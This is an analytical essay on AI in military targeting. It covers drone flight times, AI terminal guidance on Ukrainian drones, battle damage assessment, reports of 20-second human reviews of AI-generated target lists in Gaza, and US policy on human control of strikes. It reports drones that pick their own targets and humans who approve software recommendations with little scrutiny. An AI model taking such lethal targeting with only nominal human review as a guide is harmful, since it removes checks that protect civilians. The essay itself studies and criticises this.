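Flight time matters most against a moving target. At about 48 km/h, a missile launcher could drive about 3 km during the ballistic missile's flight, 11 km during the cruise missile's and nearly 90 km during the Hornet's. A fuel depot does not move, but a long flight gives its defenders more time. Colonel Pavlenko, a Ukrainian officer, told Janes (2026) that when Russia launches hundreds of drones from 200 km away, they do not arrive together, which gives his side time to react.

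### Putting the weapon next to the sensor

The distance between weapons and their targets was one reason General John Jumper pushed in early 2001 to arm the Predator drone. Carrying a Hellfire missile on board cut the wait for a strike from perhaps 20 minutes to well under a minute, the time the missile takes to fly a few kilometres. Air Force officials said in 2003 that they could also match a Predator's images with coordinates in less than a minute. Better processing made this possible, but it would have helped little if the nearest weapon had still been 20 minutes away.

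The same arrangement protects the chain against jamming, because fewer messages have to pass between aircraft. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American air-power think tank, wants the Air Force to buy more F-35 fighters and B-21 bombers partly because each can find, identify and attack a target without outside help. It expects China to attack the data links that more dispersed kill chains depend on.

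Ukraine gets a similar result from cheap drones by launching them before it has a target. *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) describes crews who send one Hornet after another on "free hunt" patrols along Russian supply roads, so the long flight happens before the find step. Shumlianskyi says the drone locks on to a vehicle from 300–500 metres away. At cruising speed, it covers that distance in 9 to 18 seconds. The time from detection to impact can therefore be very short, even though the drone may have been flying for over an hour.

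Patrols like these waste some drones, which is acceptable only because a Hornet is cheap, at less than €5,000 by one estimate. Price also affects the earlier steps. Okunev reports that crews using scarcer, more expensive Ukrainian drones of the same class spend days planning and verifying the target for a single launch.

Small quadcopters fly shorter distances, but they often take more than 20 minutes to get from launch to final approach, according to a December 2025 New York Times article reposted in full as *Ukranian Drones*. Pilots usually fly them one at a time, so Russian soldiers can escape between attacks. Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, has developed software that lets one pilot send dozens of drones to a waiting point near the target, where pilots can take control of them in turn. In a separate attack, on a howitzer in a log-roofed bunker inside Russia, four drones struck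 two minutes or less apart. Each drone's flight takes as long as before, but the interval between attacks falls from 20 minutes to two.

### Choosing and redirecting a weapon

RUSI lists weapon-to-target matching among Maven's tools. A more distant weapon can sometimes reach a target sooner than the nearest one. A drone flying at 110 km/h takes 16 minutes to reach a target 30 km away, while a jet 150 km away takes less than ten. Choosing the jet saves about seven minutes, far more than the few seconds the software saves on the calculation. An officer can compare two weapons as well as the software can. Software is more useful for comparing fifty with different fuel, munitions and routes, but it can't help if every suitable weapon is far away.

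Redirecting a weapon in flight can save more time. A Tomahawk missile that can receive a new target by satellite might be only 50 km from a launcher that has just appeared. It could reach the launcher in about three and a half minutes, while a new missile fired from 200 km away would need about 14. Redirecting the missile leaves its original target unstruck for the moment, so somebody has to decide which target matters more.

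Some weapons need updates in flight even when the target stays the same. The Mitchell Institute gives the example of the AIM-120, an air-to-air missile that receives the target's position by data link during the first part of its flight. Without these updates, the target may be outside the missile's view when the missile switches on its own radar. Faster tracking software can keep the updates current, but if an enemy jams the link, the attack may fail and have to start again.

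### Guiding a drone through its last seconds

Ukraine put AI on its attack drones mainly because of jamming. A pilot steers an ordinary quadcopter by radio while watching its video. Jammers near a valuable target can break the link just before the drone arrives. With terminal guidance, the pilot places a cursor over the target and hands control to software on the drone, which follows the target in the camera image and steers towards it without a radio signal.

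The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from hitting a warehouse at Borysivka, near the Russian border. The third attempt used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The Bumblebee lost its connection during the descent but still hit the building.

Published success rates vary, but they all point to a large improvement:

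- Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI raised the accuracy of small piloted drones from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent.
- CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives an increase from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and says that one or two drones can often do the work of eight or nine.
- RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report in Le Monde, says that the first ten test launches with a module called TFL-1 all hit. A module with a true success rate of 80 percent would manage this about one time in nine.

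Terminal guidance doesn't make a drone fly faster. It saves time because crews have to repeat fewer attacks. If each attempt takes *t* minutes and succeeds with probability *p*, and a crew launches one drone at a time, the average time until a hit is

T = t/p

If each flight takes 20 minutes, a hit takes an average of 133 minutes at a 15 percent success rate and 27 minutes at a 75 percent rate. Software that works only in the last few seconds of flight can therefore make the engage step five times faster.

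The real gain is less certain. CSIS relied on interviews with officers and manufacturers, and notes that some users count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough. The two starting rates, 10–20 and 30–50 percent, differ enough to suggest that the sources measured different things. A Ukrainian captain who works with such drones told The New York Times that they tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. His account and the higher success rates can both be true if most attacks involve jamming or an average pilot.

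AI guidance has spread quickly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. By the end of that year, one company, NORDA Dynamics, had delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance reached mid-range drones in large numbers in 2026. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets in three months, about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance.

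The deputy drone commander of one special forces unit told Okunev that the unit now hits as many targets in a day as it used to in a week. He warned against giving the Hornet all the credit, since the crews had also gained experience, improved their tactics and sped up their decisions.

AI also helps drones reach the area. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) quotes Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that when jamming disrupts satellite navigation, onboard computers work out the drone's position by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite pictures.

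Nobody can call off an attack that a drone finishes without a link. NORDA's early modules took control 400 metres from the target, and by summer 2025 its modules could do so from 2,000 metres. At 70 miles an hour, this lengthens the unsupervised flight from about 13 seconds to just over a minute, enough time for a civilian to walk up to the target vehicle. The software can also fly the drone into obstacles. Shumlianskyi cites reports of Hornets that missed because the automatic dive failed to account for small ones.

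Some drones also select their own targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and an analysis of the wreckage showed that it had chosen the target itself, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). In such an attack, the software does any target identification during the flight.

### Finding out what the strike did

Battle damage assessment compares information from before and after a strike. Smith describes three phases. Analysts first judge the physical damage, such as a hole in a roof, and then the functional damage, meaning whether the target can still do its job. Finally, they assess the effect on the wider system. For example, destroying one radar may achieve little if nearby radars can cover the same area. Staff combine the result with a review of how the weapons performed and recommend whether to attack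 again.

The first phase needs a new look at the target, so it can wait for the same scarce drones and satellites that the find step uses. Smoke or cloud may delay it further. Functional damage often takes longer to judge, because a picture of a collapsed tunnel entrance does not show whether the launchers inside still work. Analysts may have to wait to see whether the enemy clears the rubble or a damaged radar starts transmitting again.

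Assessment has been a weak point in American air campaigns for decades. In Bosnia in 1995, satellites and drones produced more data than the assessment team could handle, and the headquarters had no permanent staff for the work. In Iraq in 2003, assessment fell behind in the early days, partly because satellite pictures arrived late. Planners had little sense of their progress. Smith also blames a lack of trained analysts and realistic exercises. Better training helped in the war against Islamic State, but only with the first two phases of assessment. He found no case of a team effectively assessing damage to a whole enemy system during a war.

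Slow damage assessment wastes weapons. A commander who cannot wait for the assessment must either bomb a target that may already be destroyed or leave one that may still work. Over Kosovo and Serbia in 1999, NATO used many guided munitions on targets that did not need another attack. US forces used nearly 8,500 guided munitions in that campaign, and another 30 days at the same rate might have emptied the American stockpile.

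The quickest way to assess damage is to have a drone watching when the weapon lands. Ukraine's defence minister said that drone video had confirmed all 819,737 successful drone strikes his forces counted in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). Such video can show within seconds whether a drone hit, but it is less reliable for judging what effect the hit had. At Borysivka, a second drone filmed the Bumblebee exploding against the warehouse wall, but it remained unclear whether the attack had harmed any Russian soldiers.

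Software can speed up the reading of this evidence, but faster reading does not shorten the wait for the next satellite pass. RUSI lists post-strike assessment among Maven's functions, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that the system can review damage reports after an attack.

As with image recognition, a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge an automated assessment tool. Suppose a force attacks 1,000 targets and destroys 800, and a tool judges 90 percent of both the destroyed and the surviving targets correctly. It will report 20 of the 200 survivors as destroyed, so the force will leave them alone. It will also report 80 destroyed targets as survivors. Of the 260 repeat strikes it recommends, 80 would be unnecessary, or nearly a third. (These rates are invented.)

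Even a correct damage assessment can miss civilian deaths, because it measures damage to the target. If analysts believe that a building is a barracks, a picture of its collapsed roof looks like success. Finding out who was inside takes other evidence, such as witnesses, hospital records or local news.

The faster a force strikes, the more attacks it makes before damage assessments arrive. If it hits 1,000 targets a day and needs two days to assess each one, it will have struck 2,000 before the first assessment is complete. If an outdated database makes one target in 100 wrong, about 20 of those strikes will hit the wrong place before anyone can discover the fault. Halving the assessment time would halve that number, but faster targeting alone would increase it.

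Recognising an error can take far longer than two days. The Trump administration initially blamed Iran for the school strike at Minab and was still investigating four weeks later, according to Chatham House. In January 2025, the Pentagon sent a letter of condolence to the brother of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, whom a US strike had killed in Iraq. The letter, which Airwars obtained, did not mention the circumstances of the strike. When asked, the military said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 in which US forces had reportedly used AI for targeting.

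## Does faster detection create pressure to remove human checks?

Critics of military AI often argue that faster detection will wear away human checks even if nobody plans to remove them. The argument has four premises:

1. AI produces more candidate targets.
2. The capacity for human review does not grow to match.
3. Targets that wait for review carry a military cost.
4. Armed forces respond by thinning or removing the review.

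A force with long queues and impatient commanders can still keep its human checks if it finds another way to deal with the backlog.

### Does AI produce more targets?

In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran. That figure counts strikes, and many of the targets were on a list before the war, so Maven's reported rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets processed per day is better evidence of faster detection. An officer told Beckett that the intelligence staff could not keep up with the incoming data during the war against Islamic State. Software that reads all of the data will presumably find targets that people missed.

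However, more detections don't have to mean more nominations. Software can merge duplicates and discard tractors mistaken for launchers before a person sees them. The enemy also has a limited number of launchers, so once a model has found them all, any further candidates are false alarms, which commanders have good reason to filter out. This limit is weaker when software scores people by how likely they are to be fighters, because a force can lengthen its list by accepting lower scores.

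### Does review capacity keep up?

Stanley told the subcommittee that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people", and he presented AI as the way to avoid this. A force that saves on analysts without hiring more reviewers plans for detection to outpace review. Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists reportedly shrank before the Iran war, although the command disputes by how much.

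An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that hiring would not fully solve the problem. Repeating the AI's analysis gives up most of the speed, but a reviewer who doesn't repeat it can't verify the reasoning and can only catch obvious errors. The article compares this with a Microsoft programme in which American "digital escorts" entered code changes for engineers in China who maintained US government systems. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand the changes, so they mostly approved whatever they received.

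But a force can choose how many reviewers it has. If 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000, it could retrain some of the others as reviewers. More than 50,000 people now use Maven, so a force probably has enough people who can open a file, but it is short of people who can judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, or who have the authority to approve a strike. Training more lawyers takes several years, so a force can't do it in the first week of a war.

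### What does waiting cost?

A launcher may drive away while its file waits for review. The Cipher Brief's clearest example of a harmful delay comes from computer security, where attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws. According to an industry tracker, the average time from disclosure to the first known attack fell from about a year in 2021 to a month in 2025 and less than a day in 2026. A software patch that waits two days for human approval may now arrive too late.

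Delay matters much less for a fuel depot or a naval base, which will still be there tomorrow. A force can start by reviewing the targets likely to disappear soonest, such as launchers. Delay may also not matter when something else limits the number of strikes. If aircraft can hit 300 targets a day and reviewers clear 400, halving the review time adds no strikes.

### What else can a force do about a backlog?

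If λ targets arrive per hour, each review takes *m* minutes and *n* reviewers are working, the queue stays under control only if

λ*m*/60 ≤ *n*

A force can therefore raise *n*, lower λ or lower *m*. It can lower *m* by giving reviewers better tools or by having them look less carefully.

| Response | How it shortens the queue | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | More people check targets at once | Training takes years |
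| Fewer nominations | Analysts drop weak candidates before review | They may drop a real target |
| Delegation downward | More officers can approve strikes | Those officers may have less information |
| Approval in advance | Commanders set rules for a whole class of targets | The rules may not fit the case, or the facts may change |
| Tools for reviewers | Software gathers the evidence and flags old records | Reviewers may trust the software too much |
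| Thinner review | Each target gets less attention | Reviewers catch fewer mistakes |

Central Command used delegation and advance approval in Iraq in 2003, so less thorough review is not inevitable. It is still tempting because it needs no budget or training and can start immediately. It is also hard to detect, because a record of approval looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the file or ten seconds.

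### "Planned Dynamic" strikes against Islamic State

American staff in Iraq found a way around slow approvals long before the current AI systems. Beckett describes a strike cell at the US Embassy in Baghdad that faced what two of its veterans, Dana Pittard and Wes Bryant, call a "very restrictive and time-consuming process". Pittard, a general, recalled anxious calls from the embassy, the State Department, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, all seeking reassurance before a strike. The cell invented a procedure it called "Planned Dynamic", which bypassed joint doctrine and allowed strikes in as little as three hours, when the normal route could take weeks.

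This is good evidence that staff who face long delays will look for a shortcut, but much weaker evidence that they drop checks. The cell's name suggests that it handled planned targets under the rules for dynamic ones, which also call for positive identification and a damage estimate. Beckett does not list the steps the cell left out, or compare civilian casualties under the two procedures. If the cell mainly avoided repeated vetting by distant offices, it may have lost very little. The three-hour figure is also the fastest case, and the figure of weeks is one officer's memory of a bad case, so the typical time saved was probably smaller.

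No flood of AI detections caused these delays, so AI is not necessary for this kind of pressure, though it could add to it.

### Twenty-second reviews in Gaza

The most serious allegations of cursory human review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that scored people by how likely they were to be militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said this was often just long enough to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army had approved this reliance on Lavender's lists after a sample check found them about 90 percent accurate.

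The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and military directives.

These accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but less directly over the reviews, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. A rule can require an independent check without ensuring that officers spend long on it. Records of when each officer opened and approved each file could show how long the reviews took, but outsiders don't have them.

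At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve 180 targets an hour, more than twice the pace that a Maven user described to Katrina Manson. If the 90 percent accuracy figure is right, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 mistakes, and checking that each person is a man would catch few of them.

The officers' account fits the premise that forces cut back their reviews, but the cause seems to differ from the one in the argument. The Cipher Brief, summarising the same reporting, writes that operators faced extreme pressure to strike at a high pace and relied on Lavender to supply the targets. In that case, commanders already wanted strikes at that pace and would have wanted them even with a slower detector. The software made it possible to meet that demand.

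### US changes in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. CBS News reported the same month that he had relaxed the limits on air strikes and special-forces raids outside conventional battlefields, which let commanders approve more of them without the White House. His department also cut its civilian-protection staff. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on the department's measures to prevent civilian harm. In Amnesty International USA's *Inspector General's Report Finds Pentagon Is Violating U.S. Law* (2026), Amanda Klasing, the group's head of government relations, said the report confirmed that the administration was "shredding" those measures.

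The changes of 2026 concern AI more directly. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), on 9 January Hegseth required companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. On 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons.

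On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A memo two months later set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command for autonomous weapons creates an organisation whose job is to use more of them, though it does not in itself remove the need for a person to approve a strike.

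### Did AI cause these changes, or did politics?

The changes of 2025 do not look like a response to backlogs of AI-generated targets. Such a response should have come after the backlogs and mainly affected the targets in the queue. But the changes came a year before the Iran war, and the relaxed strike limits applied to raids and strikes outside conventional battlefields, where there are comparatively few targets. Hegseth said he removed the lawyers because they might obstruct orders, not because they had too much work. The first Trump administration had similarly loosened the rules in Somalia some months before Maven arrived there.

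Faster detection also does not explain why the administration decided to use force in a new way against alleged drug boats. Amnesty International USA's *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act NDAA Markup* (2026) counts nearly 200 people killed in strikes in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific between September 2025 and June 2026, and argues that these appear to be extrajudicial executions. Whether or not the strikes were legal, a campaign of that size could hardly have overwhelmed a modern targeting staff.

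AI matters more in the 2026 policies, but mostly because of competition. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) quotes Hegseth telling senators "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and naming targeting cycles among AI's uses. A government that fears a rival will be faster may loosen its rules even if its own reviewers have no backlog.

Political decisions and AI can also make each other's effects worse. Suppose weaker checks raise the share of strikes on wrong targets from 1 to 2 percent. That adds one mistake in a campaign of 100 strikes and 130 in a campaign of 13,000. So even when politics is the main cause of the weaker checks, AI can increase the harm they do by making more strikes possible.

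The school strike at Minab is the most plausible case of haste removing a check, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings in a rush to provide targets. But the deadline came from the planned start of the war, not from faster detection.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

Senior officers have repeatedly promised that people will make the final decision to strike, Task & Purpose reports. Stanley's written statement calls Maven a tool to "amplify human judgment". Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. But a person can make the final decision in 20 seconds or in two days, and the official promises don't set a minimum time or standard of evidence for it.

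The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The current version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

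The January AI memo probably did not repeal the requirement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) suggested in March that the memo had "apparently removed" it, but Liang, writing several months later, still described it as an established part of the directive. The rewrite of the directive may repeal it, however. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to produce an update, which it must then review every year. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A system that chooses its own targets could meet that standard if a commander had authorised it to do so.

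The directive also covers only weapons. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, this excludes software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets, including Maven. They attribute this gap to an assumption that such software leaves human judgment intact. If reviewers accept almost everything the software recommends, that assumption is wrong, and a decision that is only nominally human is not subject to the rules for automated ones.

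At a hearing of the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including Klasing, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment. The warning is consistent with the officers' accounts from Gaza. But none of the listed witnesses represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing could not compare the critics' view with the records of people who run these reviews.

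### Missile defence

Some defensive systems already fire without waiting for approval. Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles, has to destroy an incoming rocket-propelled grenade within milliseconds. The time left for human review is

*r* = *t* − *w*

where *t* is the time until the threat arrives or the target escapes, and *w* is the time that the sensors and weapon need. A grenade flying 250 metres a second from 100 metres away arrives in 0.4 seconds. Even if *w* were zero, a person could not do anything useful in that time.

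Larger systems leave a little more time. Operators of the Navy's Aegis system can veto its automatic pairing of weapons with targets, but they no longer have to approve it. A missile 20 kilometres from a ship and flying towards it at 300 metres a second will arrive in about 67 seconds. If detection and interception take 30 seconds, the crew has about 37 seconds to decide. If eight missiles arrive together, the crew has less than five seconds for each.

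The case for removing prior human approval is strongest in automated air defence. The crew must act before the incoming weapon arrives, and may die if it waits. The target is usually a munition with nobody aboard, so a mistake normally just wastes an interceptor. The system also protects a small area, and a person decides when to switch it on. Summers calls automated air defence the closest precedent for AI targeting, but notes that it works within narrow limits that people set beforehand.

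In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew. The operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact.

Most offensive strikes don't have this physical deadline. If a launcher will be in the open for 30 minutes and an armed drone overhead needs one minute to hit it, *r* is 29 minutes. For a building that has stood for a decade, *r* can be weeks. The target may also contain people the sensors cannot detect. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds that engineers train modern AI instead of programming its rules, so its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict. Those conditions are far more common in cities than in the air around a ship.

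The reasoning carries over best to a strike on a launcher that is about to fire. The strike is offensive in form, but its purpose is defensive and it must happen before the launch, since waiting may let a missile hit a city. Even then, the launcher's crew needs time to raise the missile, which may be enough for a short human review. For cases that would leave only ten seconds, a commander can approve a narrow rule in advance, such as one that lets drones attack a raised missile in a specified stretch of desert.

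The Cipher Brief argues that a force with human review will lose to an enemy without it, because the enemy will make decisions orders of magnitude faster. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are all trying to take people out of the decision. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement.

An enemy's speed shortens only some deadlines. It reduces *r* if the enemy can shoot first or move the target sooner, but it doesn't reduce the time available to check whether a former barracks is now a school. Coffman's example is fast because it skips identification, much as a landmine does. Another retired officer in the same article cites landmines as weapons that can't tell friend from foe. The Cipher Brief does not argue for full autonomy in lethal decisions. It calls for rules that separate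 reversible actions, such as installing a software patch, from irreversible ones, such as a strike.

### A minimum of five seconds

The policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* that at least five seconds should pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She bases the number partly on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding improves with more time, but the gains diminish after about seven seconds. She also cites combat research in which a ten-second delay in position updates made identification significantly worse.

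Commanders could waive the rule when necessary, and it would not apply to systems that intercept incoming munitions. Elsewhere, it would cause very little delay. The pauses for 1,000 targets would add up to 83 minutes, and reviewers could go through many of the targets in parallel.

A five-second minimum would also achieve little in the most worrying cases. The reported 20-second reviews in Gaza were four times that long, and the Patriot operator in 2003 may also have had more than five seconds. A targeting officer may need longer than a driver taking the wheel, because the driver can see the road while the officer may have to open several reports and a recent picture. Viteznik concedes that five seconds would not have fixed the Patriot problem and calls the figure a minimum that commanders can add to. That minimum would stop a force from connecting recommendations directly to weapons. To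 prevent careless approval, a rule would have to set a longer time for targets that can wait.

Another approach is to limit how much work each reviewer may take on. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other conditions, the speed and scale of military AI systems stay within their users' cognitive capacities. A moratorium would also halt tools that help reviewers find schools and hospitals. A force could apply the capacity condition without a moratorium. If it thinks a fixed target needs 12 minutes of review, it could cap each reviewer at five an hour. Commanders who wanted more strikes than their reviewers could check would then have to hire more reviewers or nominate fewer targets.

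### Deciding in advance

In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli argues that human judgment should come before the operation, when there is time for it. His model is the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, in which seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on two sites in about 25 minutes. Planners had spent several years matching the weapons to the targets, so the crews carried out decisions that others had already made and tested. Oktenli contrasts this with the 2026 war, in which he thinks the compressed targeting cycle left no time to check old data.

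He answers two objections. The first is that a few nuclear sites, watched for years, are much easier to strike accurately than thousands of targets. He accepts this, but says it doesn't explain why nothing at Minab forced anyone to ask whether the old data was still accurate. The second is that forces cannot script every operation. He agrees, and asks only that operations, however fast, include a point where an inspector can see who exercised authority and who validated the data.

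But Minab is a poor example for his case. The school was a fixed target with an out-of-date record, and targets of that kind are usually chosen in advance. The databases also reportedly displayed warnings, so the problem was less that a checkpoint was missing than that commanders could override it. Approval in advance is safe only if it expires, so a force could require a new picture within, say, 30 days before a strike and refuse to release coordinates without one.

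### Allied red cards

A "red card" is the right of a country in a coalition to refuse to take part in a strike that breaches its own rules of engagement. Oktenli warns that AI could make this right meaningless, because a national representative needs time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis. He writes that NATO's current standards do not cover how a red card should work when targeting takes seconds.

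Allied vetoes are slow, as NATO found over Kosovo, but allies can save time by reviewing the same file simultaneously. If each country spends two minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take it about 33 hours of work, or just over four people on eight-hour shifts. Countries could also declare in advance which kinds of target they will not help to attack, so that software could route those strikes to other forces. This would let each country control its own participation, but it would not necessarily protect the people at the target, since the United States could still strike with its own aircraft.

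### Redesigned oversight and records of each decision

Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must remain human, before they fully integrate the software into their forces. He also wants the technology that speeds up targeting to improve oversight of targeting. For example, Maven could show a reviewer the age of each record, search for evidence that contradicts the recommendation, and log how long the review took. Stanley reports that some of the Pentagon's AI agents already give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict.

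Allies will find it hard to agree on a list of human judgments because they disagree about law and politics. Even a good list can fail if the reviewer has 20 seconds for each judgment. Tools that draw on the same database as the original recommendation may also repeat the recommendation's errors. These are reasons to test the tools on old cases with known mistakes and count how many of those mistakes reviewers catch.

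Several bills in Congress would require some of this:

- The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would make the Pentagon keep records of target-selection data and logic, give operators ways to intervene, and track failures and near misses. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's part in it.
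- The House committee's version is less specific but would reach software that recommends targets or weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.
- A separate bipartisan bill, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), would require meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker for every intentionally lethal strike by an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon.

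The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It would strengthen oversight mainly through the records it requires, which could make it possible for the first time to check whether reviewers spend less time on each target as the number of targets rises. Enforcement is less certain. The bill would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
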